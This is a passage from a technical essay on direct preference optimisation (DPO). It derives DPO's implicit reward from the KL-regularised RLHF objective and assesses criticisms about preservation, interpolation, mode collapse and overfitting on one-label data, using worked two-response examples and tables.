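# DPO's implicit reward: its effects on regularisation and interpolation, and the explicit alternatives

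## How human comparisons become a training objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no reward model and uses a single loss function over the language model's own probabilities. The reward is called an "implicit reward" because it exists only as a quantity that can be calculated from those probabilities. Developers still use DPO in 2026. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying it to two new models after supervised fine-tuning, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists it among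 the three usual ingredients of post-training.

One criticism of the implicit reward itself began with *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2024 preprint from Amazon Web Services. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) argued that DPO and its relatives can make a model worse on prompts where it was already good, and that weakening the regularisation moves the model towards a single answer instead of the spread of human preferences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a successor written with Lemin Kong of the Chinese University of Hong Kong for ICML 2025, sharpened both criticisms and proposed EXPO, a pair of losses with no implicit reward. Both criticisms trace back to the step in DPO's derivation that expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

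### Policies, references and comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It generates a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

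The model defines a probability distribution over responses, so it is a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities.

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. A frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, begins as an identical copy, and developers want it to improve without moving too far from the reference. Sometimes the original fine-tuned model is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues did not know which model had produced the responses in Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses.

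Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). In the textbook set-up, the reference policy generates two responses to a prompt and a person picks one. People disagree, so Hu and colleagues treat each label as a random draw from a population of evaluators, and write $p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ for the probability that an evaluator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. One can estimate this probability from many labels on the same pair, but with only one label per pair the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, and DPO then behaves quite differently.

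The smallest example that shows the disputed behaviour has one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. Suppose people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, and consider two starting points. The *matched reference* gives A a probability of 0.8, the same as the human share, and the *even reference* gives it 0.5. With only two responses, we can work out by hand which policy a given loss produces. A real language model chooses among vastly more responses, so the example leaves out a lot, in particular how training on one response affects others.

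### From comparisons to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links preferences to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2).$$

The preference probability itself is $\sigma$ of that difference, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. In the example, an 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1, so A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 4\approx 1.39$ (all logarithms here are natural). A unanimous preference would need an infinite difference.

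The model makes a substantive assumption about how people's preferences fit together. If people prefer response A to B at odds of 4 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C at 12 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so the model also leaves the reward's absolute level undetermined, and DPO depends on this.

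The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the comparisons. Typically this is the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is ordinary maximum likelihood: it finds the rewards under which the labels that people gave are most probable.

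The second stage trains the policy on those rewards, with a penalty for leaving the reference:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Hu and colleagues write λ for it; keeping the commoner β leaves λ free for the EXPO losses.) The penalty itself is a Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a single prompt,

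$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. For a policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 and a reference that is even between A and B, the divergence is about 0.19 in the direction RLHF uses and 0.22 in the other. The difference is much larger for a policy that always answers A. Its divergence is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ in RLHF's direction but infinite in the other, where B's zero probability is in the denominator. The RLHF penalty for dropping a response altogether is therefore finite, and a reward difference that is large relative to β will push the probability of the lower-reward response close to zero.

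Rafailov and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, so a policy that strays far from that text can earn high scores for poor responses. The penalty also keeps responses varied and prevents the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. This last reason matters in the later dispute, because Hu and colleagues object to such collapse when β becomes small.

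RLHF is awkward to run. Because text is discrete, developers cannot differentiate the second objective directly, so they use reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has to generate fresh responses from the policy throughout training, and Liu and colleagues point out that it also needs a "critic" model to estimate values, in addition to the policy, the reference and the reward model.

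### Removing the reward model

DPO starts from the fact that the second-stage objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective for that prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of $\sum_y \pi(y)\big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\big]$. Now define a new distribution,

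$$\pi_r(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi_r$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)-\log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest (zero) when its two arguments coincide, the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself. The optimum of RLHF is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, normalised.

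The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi_r(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\times\exp\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The reference model supplies the initial odds between two responses, and the difference in their rewards multiplies those odds. A difference equal to β multiplies them by about 2.7, and one ten times as large by about 22,000. When β is very large compared with the difference, the multiplier is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

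Researchers knew this solution well before DPO but could not easily use it, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and estimating the sum from samples takes a lot of computation.

Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

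$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

This is the *reparameterisation*: the reward is now a function of the policy that would be optimal for it. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still present, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the RLHF optimum for the true reward, then

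$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

All that remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. Write $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. The loss is then

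$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the *implicit reward*, $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$. Training needs no samples from the policy and no reinforcement learning.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted more heavily the more the implicit reward favours the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate. At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same loss ($\log 2$) and the same weight, however good or bad the reference model was on that prompt.

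Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution does not restrict which rewards the model can learn. Any reward consistent with Bradley-Terry equals the implicit reward of some policy plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. If the critics are right, the problem must therefore lie in which policy the loss favours and how it uses the reference policy.

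In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a separate term in the objective. DPO's loss has no such term. The reference appears only as a divisor inside the log-ratios, and β only as a multiplier in front of them. The claim that DPO still keeps the policy near the reference depends on a derivation that assumes the policy can be any distribution. Hu and colleagues stressed in their preprint that early stopping, weight decay and finite model capacity break this assumption in practice.

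Rafailov and colleagues' experiments gave good reason to adopt DPO anyway. In one, they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward for continuations of film reviews, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference policy over 22 training runs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In another, GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts. It preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. The film-review result is strong evidence that DPO optimises the RLHF objective well, since that objective consists of reward and KL divergence. It doesn't show whether the policy that best satisfies the objective is the one we should want.

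### Two candidate targets

Suppose the human preferences were known exactly and the reference did not matter. Which policy should training produce? The *preference-matching policy* is the one whose probability ratios equal the human preference odds:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)+\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exactly one policy satisfies this for all pairs, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{r^*(x,y)}$. In the example, it gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Hu and colleagues call this policy "BT-optimal". The 2024 preprint defined the label more loosely, requiring only that the policy give more probability to whichever response people prefer. A policy that gives A 0.51 would meet that definition, as would one that gives A 1, so the criticism depends on the exact definition.

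The *single-answer policy* puts all probability on the response with the highest reward. Maximising reward alone produces this policy, because the average reward is highest when the best response gets all the probability. In the example, the policy always answers A.

The two targets differ most when people are nearly evenly split. Hu and colleagues describe a case with three responses, where people like the first very slightly more than the second and strongly dislike the third. The preference-matching policy produces the first two about equally often and avoids the third, while the single-answer policy produces only the first. With only two responses, if support for one falls from 51% to 49%, the preference-matching policy produces it two percentage points less often, while the single-answer policy switches entirely to the other.

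Hu and colleagues favour matching when the goal is a model with varied output that reflects degrees of preference. It may not suit every case. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to assert half the time.

### The two tests

Hu and colleagues judge losses by two criteria, both stated in terms of the policy that minimises the loss.

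*Preservation* concerns a reference that already equals the preference-matching policy on some prompts (the good set) and is far from it on others (the bad set). A loss passes if its minimiser, with a single β for all prompts, leaves the reference unchanged on the good set and moves closer to the preference-matching policy on the bad set. The second requirement excludes methods that change nothing. β must be the same for all prompts because protecting the good set with a huge β of its own would require knowing in advance which prompts belong to it.

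The A/B example becomes a complete preservation test if the matched and even references belong to two different prompts, each with the same 80% preference for A. To pass, a loss must keep A at 0.8 on the first prompt and move it from 0.5 towards 0.8 on the second. Hu and colleagues use the same situation, a good prompt and a bad prompt with identical preference probabilities, to formally prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, fails.

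*Interpolation* concerns what happens as the regularisation goes from very strong to nil. At the strong end the policy should equal the reference. *Strong interpolation* means that the policy arrives at the preference-matching policy at the other end; *weak interpolation* means that it arrives at the single-answer policy. For settings in between, the definition requires only that the policy lie between the two ends, without specifying a path. In the example, the probability of A would move like this:

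| Starting point | Strong interpolation | Weak interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched reference | stays at 0.8 | from 0.8 to 1 |
| Even reference | from 0.5 to 0.8 | from 0.5 to 1 |

No loss can have both weak and strong interpolation unless the preference-matching policy already puts all its probability on one answer. The two properties lead to different policies, and Hu and colleagues use "strong" for the one they prefer. The names are a little misleading, because they suggest that any loss with the strong property also has the weak one.

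Neither test is an agreed standard. The paper that proposed them also introduced EXPO, a method designed to pass both, and it acknowledges that the importance of strong interpolation may depend on the application. The same is true of preservation, because "good" in that test means close to the preference-matching policy. A developer who wanted the model to give the best-liked answer every time would consider a reference model that matches human preferences unfinished, and would see raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.8 towards 1 as progress.

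## DPO when preference probabilities are known

Suppose that enough people have compared every pair of responses for us to know the human preference probabilities exactly, and that the policy can be any probability distribution. Both assumptions favour DPO. They remove label noise and network limits, so any remaining fault must come from the loss or the objective behind it.

### Adding log-odds

Take one pair of responses and write $p$ for the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Let $u$ be the difference between their implicit rewards,

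$$u=\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_1)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_2).$$

The first response wins a share $p$ of the comparisons and the second wins the rest, so the average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

The derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u)-p$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(u)=p$, which means that $u$ equals the human log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing $u$ out in full and dividing by β gives the optimum:

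$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

DPO divides the human log-odds by $\beta$ and adds the result to the reference's log-odds. Equivalently, it multiplies the reference's odds by the human odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

With more than two responses, one policy has to meet this condition for every pair at once. The Bradley-Terry model guarantees that it can, because the human log-odds are then differences of rewards, and the policy $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}$ satisfies all the conditions together. It doesn't matter how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears, since this policy minimises the loss on each of them separately. (If the preferences did not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs would pull against each other and their frequencies would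 matter.)

The size of the step depends on β and on how strongly people prefer one response, but not on how good the reference already was. Even if the reference already matches human preferences, DPO moves the policy on every prompt except those where people are evenly split.

### The two references

In the running example people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, so the human odds are 4 to 1 and DPO multiplies the reference's odds by $4^{1/\beta}$. The optimal probability of A is then:

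| β | Matched reference (starts at 0.8) | Even reference (starts at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The matched reference starts at odds of 4 to 1, and at β=1 DPO turns them into 16 to 1. Preservation requires A's probability to stay at 0.8, so DPO fails that test at every finite β. Moving from the reference to the optimum lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.500. Because the loss depends on the policy only through $u$, it falls by the same amount on the prompt with the even reference, where moving is an improvement. Hu and colleagues describe losses of this kind as applying the same regularisation "unselectively".

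A developer could reduce the error by raising β. At β=10 the matched reference moves only from 0.8 to 0.821, but the even reference, which needed to reach 0.8, reaches only 0.535. The error is larger when the reference overstates the human preference. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, DPO at β=1 pushes A further from the target, to 0.973.

The even reference does reach the preference-matching policy at β=1, which might suggest that β=1 is simply the right setting. It is right here only because an even reference has log-odds of zero, so nothing is left in the sum but the human log-odds. For two responses in general, DPO matches the human preference when

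$$\beta=\frac{\text{human log-odds}}{\text{human log-odds}-\text{reference log-odds}}.$$

If the reference gives A a probability of 0.2, the right β is 0.5. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, no positive β works. A developer would need a separate β for each prompt and would have to know the human preferences already to choose it. With three or more responses and an uneven reference, usually no β matches all the preferences.

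With an even reference, the policy overshoots the preference odds when β is below 1. At β=0.1, its odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. As β falls, the policy therefore moves from the reference, through the policy that matches the preferences, towards a single answer.

### The proof of weak interpolation

Hu and colleagues prove the general version of this result in Proposition 3.4. They assume that the reference policy generates the pairs, that people label them according to the true preference probabilities, and that these probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, DPO has weak but not strong interpolation.

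Because no preference is unanimous and the number of possible responses is finite, the true reward is finite for every response. This reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which does not depend on the reference policy. Hu and colleagues' proof then uses the correspondence between rewards and policies from DPO's derivation. If the policy can be any distribution, the DPO minimiser is the policy whose implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}$.

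As β goes to zero, any reward difference, however small, multiplies the odds by a factor that grows without bound, so the response with the highest reward gets all the probability. As β goes to infinity, the factor goes to 1 and the policy returns to the reference. DPO therefore lacks the strong property, since the preference-matching policy gives probability to more than one response when no preference is unanimous.

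The argument covers only the two limits of β, although the definition also requires the policy to lie between them for intermediate β. It clearly does when there are only two responses. With more responses, the odds between any two still move in one direction as β falls, but the probability of a single response can rise and then fall. For example, the response with the second-highest reward may gain probability at first, if the reference favours it, and later lose it to the best response. The proposition also needs a unique best response. If two responses tie for the highest reward, the odds between them stay the same as under the reference at every β, so they share the probability as β approaches 0.

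The condition that no preference be unanimous matters in practice because it excludes data with one label per pair from the proposition. A unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, and dividing them by β leaves them infinite, so β has no effect.

### RLHF has the same optimum

Hu and colleagues attribute the two failures to the implicit reward, describing them in their abstract as "underappreciated artifacts of the reparameterizations" on which DPO and its relatives rest. We can test this against RLHF, which has no reparameterisation. With a perfect reward model and exact optimisation, RLHF produces the policy from which DPO's loss was derived, which is also DPO's optimum. Perfect RLHF would therefore produce every number in the table above, taking the matched reference from 0.8 to 0.941 at β=1 and converging to the single answer as β goes to zero.

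The critics' own work supports this reading. Their proof of Proposition 3.4 uses the RLHF objective with the true reward to find DPO's lower limit, and in the 2024 preprint Hu and colleagues wrote that the equivalence between the two methods "is exact" for data of this kind. So when preferences are known and the policy is unrestricted, DPO's failure at preservation and its weak interpolation come from the KL-regularised objective it takes from RLHF, and a flawless run of RLHF would have the same problems.

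A weaker version of the criticism of the implicit reward still holds. The reparameterisation brings the RLHF objective into DPO's loss, and a loss designed without it can target a different policy. The equality of the DPO and RLHF optima also depends on ideal conditions. When labels are scarce or training stops early, the two methods can produce different policies, and the implicit reward may well be responsible for the resulting problems.

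*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same sum of log-odds for the optimal policy in reinforcement learning without DPO, with an arbitrary reward in place of the Bradley-Terry one. It also shows how sensitive this policy is to small differences in reward. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β=0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the optimal policy makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Under these settings, a policy that stops producing most of the good answers available to it, which is called mode collapse, has solved the problem correctly.

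They also show how β balances reward against the reference policy's probabilities. In one simulation, the reference policy makes a response with reward 0.75 about 6.7 times as likely as one with reward 1. The formula predicts that the optimal policy will make the second response more likely once β falls below 0.132, and their trained policies did switch between β=0.15 and β=0.10. On this account, β determines which response is more likely rather than setting a level of diversity, and the two are equally likely only at the switching point.

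Their language-model experiment gives less clear evidence for the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. But when two answers have equal rewards, the formula keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever β is. Complete collapse fits that prediction only if those odds were already extreme, and runs that settled on 2 don't fit it at all. Some of the collapse therefore probably came from the training process, though the formula does explain why the optimum doesn't move the odds back towards an even split.

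*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states in its revised abstract for ICLR 2026 that the objective induces mode collapse whichever algorithm optimises it. DPO is one such algorithm when the preference probabilities are known and the policy is unrestricted.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward term pulls the policy towards a single answer, because maximising average reward favours concentration, and that the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The reward term then favours a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the penalty moves the policy between that proportional policy and the reference. If the reward were $e^{r^*}$, the proportional policy would be the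 preference-matching one. A KL penalty towards the reference is therefore compatible with a varied target, provided that it is combined with something other than plain reward maximisation.

Others regard the penalty as a sufficient safeguard. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that, if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. At any positive β the optimum can only approach the single-answer policy, so B keeps a positive probability in every cell of the table. At β=0.1, however, that probability is about one in a million, and users would never notice the difference between this policy and one that never gives B.

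Such values of β are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in their film-review experiment. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the exact optimum at β=0.1 gives the preferred response a probability of 0.88 when it is preferred 55% of the time, and 0.98 when it is preferred 60% of the time. Training runs may stop well short of these probabilities, but minimising the loss moves the model towards them.

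### Prior and evidence

If the objective itself produces these policies, there is a reasonable case that they aren't mistakes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. The KL-regularised optimum has the same form, with the reference as the prior and the rewards as the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues also connect the RLHF objective to "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

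If the reference is treated as a prior, the move from 0.8 to 0.941 is correct. Someone who thinks the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1, and then receives independent evidence that favours A by another factor of 4, should conclude that the odds are 16 to 1. DPO leaves the reference unchanged only when people are evenly split, just as Bayes' rule leaves a prior unchanged only when the evidence favours neither side, so there is no reason to expect DPO to pass the preservation test.

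The defence also fits what many developers want from preference training. Besides the example of a common misconception, which a model shouldn't repeat half the time, Rafailov and colleagues describe a coding assistant. It should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, even if such code is rare. Preference training for this purpose starts from the spread of human behaviour and aims to concentrate the model on the better responses.

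The critics answer that, in Bayesian terms, the calculation counts the same preference twice. Multiplying the odds is correct only when the prior and the evidence are independent. On a prompt from Hu and colleagues' good set, the reference gives A odds of 4 to 1 because people prefer A by 4 to 1, and the labels reflect that same preference. Treating the labels as new information produces odds of 16 to 1, which overstates how strongly people prefer A.

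This can easily happen in practice, because a standard way to make the reference is to fine-tune a model on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues did this for Anthropic's dialogues, and Hu and colleagues did it for their own experiments. In the example, if people compare A and B many times and A wins 80% of the comparisons, then 80% of the preferred responses are A. Fine-tuning on them by maximum likelihood gives a reference that assigns A a probability of exactly 0.8. Running DPO on the same comparisons at β=1 then raises that probability to 0.941. With more than two responses, the shares of wins no longer exactly equal the preference-matching probabilities, but both stages still learn from the same labels.

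The severity of this double counting depends on how far the reference's probabilities reflect preference, which they do only partly. A long answer will often have a lower probability than a short one of the same quality, and an unusual phrasing will have a lower probability than a common one. To the extent that the reference's odds reflect factors like these, the human labels add new information, and multiplying makes sense. The double counting is worst when the reference was trained on the same comparisons.

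The Bayesian defence is also less convincing when β is small. At β=1 the human odds enter once, but at β=0.1 they are raised to the tenth power, as though ten independent sources had each favoured A by 4 to 1. That might be reasonable if the goal were to find which response most people prefer, because enough comparisons would settle it and the model could then always give that response. It makes no sense if the goal is to estimate how often people prefer each one, because more comparisons should only make us more certain of the 80% figure.

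The KL-regularised objective can leave a good reference unchanged if the reward measures only how the reference differs from the target distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case in which the reward is positive for outputs that the reference produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often, and the optimum is exactly the target distribution. In the example, the appropriate reward would be β times the logarithm of the target probability over the reference probability. On the matched prompt, this reward is zero for both responses, and the probability of A stays at 0.8. On the even prompt, the rewards differ by $\beta\log 4$, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

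GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method with a similar correction. They raise the rewards of good answers that the reference finds improbable, by just enough to make all the good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many of the corrected runs produced both numbers about equally often. Results were weaker when they trained a chat model on open-ended questions. With the usual KL penalty, their method produced an average of 4.14 distinct answers, against 3.88 for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but this gap is too small to rely on given the statistical uncertainty in either figure.

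A complete correction of this kind cancels the reference's contribution, so the optimum is the target policy at every β, and raising β no longer brings the policy back towards the reference. If the developer's estimate of the target is wrong, the policy will reproduce the error in full, even though one reason for the penalty was to protect against such errors.

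## DPO with one label per pair and limited training

The proof that DPO moves towards a single answer as β falls doesn't cover data with one label per pair, where every observed preference is unanimous. Developers often train on such data. Hu and colleagues point out that in some public datasets, including Anthropic's dialogues, each prompt comes with two responses and one label.

### A loss with no finite minimum

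Take a prompt on which A beat B once, and let $u$ again be the difference between their implicit rewards. DPO's loss on this pair is $\log(1+e^{-u})$. It falls as $u$ rises, and its slope, $-\sigma(-u)$, never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling for as long as $u$ can grow. Since

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

and the second term is a fixed number, $u$ can go to infinity only if B's probability goes to zero. β affects how quickly the loss falls along the way, and the reference affects where training starts, but neither affects the end point. The matched and even references both finish with A at 1, at β=10 just as at β=0.1.

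Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, an alternative to DPO that gives the log-ratio a finite target. They observed that the KL regularisation gets weaker as the observed preferences get closer to unanimous, and that a small sample can easily be unanimous when the population isn't. In the running example, the single label goes to B one time in five. DPO's optimum on that prompt is then to always give B, the answer that 80% of people like less. Samples with a few more labels are still often unanimous. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, five agree 33% of the time, and ten agree 11% of the time.

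DPO can have a finite optimum even with one label per pair. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, no policy can satisfy all three labels, and the loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference's odds between the responses. In general, the optimum is finite only if, however we split the compared responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A prompt with a single labelled pair can't meet this condition.

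When the prompt has other possible responses, a loss of zero also leaves a lot undecided. It requires B to vanish while A keeps some probability, however small. A policy that gives A 1% and an unlabelled response C the other 99% does as well as one that always answers A. (This is one way the probabilities of both labelled responses can fall during training, which later methods address with a regulariser over all responses.)

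Changing the divergence doesn't remove the problem. A variant called f-DPO replaces RLHF's KL penalty with another f-divergence, a family of measures each defined by a convex function $f$. The derivative $f'$ then takes the place of the logarithm in DPO's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho_\theta(y_w))-\beta f'(\rho_\theta(y_l))\big).$$

The derivation of f-DPO requires $f'$ to be invertible and zero to lie outside its domain. Hu and colleagues argue that $f'$ must then go to minus infinity as its argument goes to zero. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the second term therefore grows without limit and the loss goes to zero, whatever the reference and for any fixed positive probability of the preferred response. For example, the derivative for the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log\frac{2v}{1+v}$, which never exceeds $\log 2$. Raising the preferred response's probability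 therefore has a bounded effect, and the loss can approach zero only if the rejected response's probability does too. Hu and colleagues credit Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) with a similar observation about DPO alone.

The effect has also been observed experimentally. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it in Azar and colleagues' synthetic experiment, where a policy chooses among a few fixed options.

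### Regularising the reward first

Ideal RLHF is no better than ideal DPO on this data, even though it has a separate reward model. The reward model's loss on the pair is also $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the two rewards. If developers fitted the reward model to convergence on one label, the gap would be infinite, and the second stage would produce the single-answer policy at every β.

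Developers can, though, regularise the reward model before they train the policy. If they add a penalty of $0.05g^2$ to the reward loss, the best gap is about 1.63. With that gap, the second stage at β=1 gives A a probability of 0.953 from the matched reference and 0.837 from the even one. At β=10 the probabilities are 0.825 and 0.541. β and the reference both affect the result again, even though there is still only one label.

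Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF seems more robust in practice because its reward models underfit. The reward gaps therefore stay finite, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

This argument is right about ordinary practice, but an implicit reward can still be regularised. A developer could add the same penalty, $0.05u^2$, to DPO's loss. With an unrestricted policy, the best $u$ would again be 1.63, and the resulting probabilities would be exactly those above. DPO does remove the separate step in which developers used to control the size of the reward. Weight decay on the policy is a poor replacement because it usually pulls the network's weights towards zero rather than towards the reference.

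### Why trained models still resemble their reference

If training reached the optimum, DPO models trained with one label per pair would assign essentially no probability to any rejected response, and β would not affect the final model. In practice, trained models still reflect their reference model, and Hu and colleagues say they do so more as β increases. They attribute this to limited training rather than to the loss.

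The training limits are quite tight. In their preprint, Hu and colleagues trained DPO on Anthropic's dialogues for one pass through the data with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. For later experiments on another preference dataset, they used $5\times10^{-7}$. A policy that starts at the reference and takes a limited number of small steps can move only so far from it, and they describe the set of policies it can reach as a constraint on the optimisation.

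The A/B example shows how stopping early gives β its influence back. Suppose A won the single comparison and training stops when the loss, which starts at 0.693, reaches some chosen value. The probability of A is then:

| β | Stop at loss 0.1: matched reference | Stop at loss 0.1: even reference | Stop at loss 0.001: matched reference | Stop at loss 0.001: even reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.834 | 0.556 | 0.889 | 0.666 |
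| 1 | 0.974 | 0.905 | almost 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

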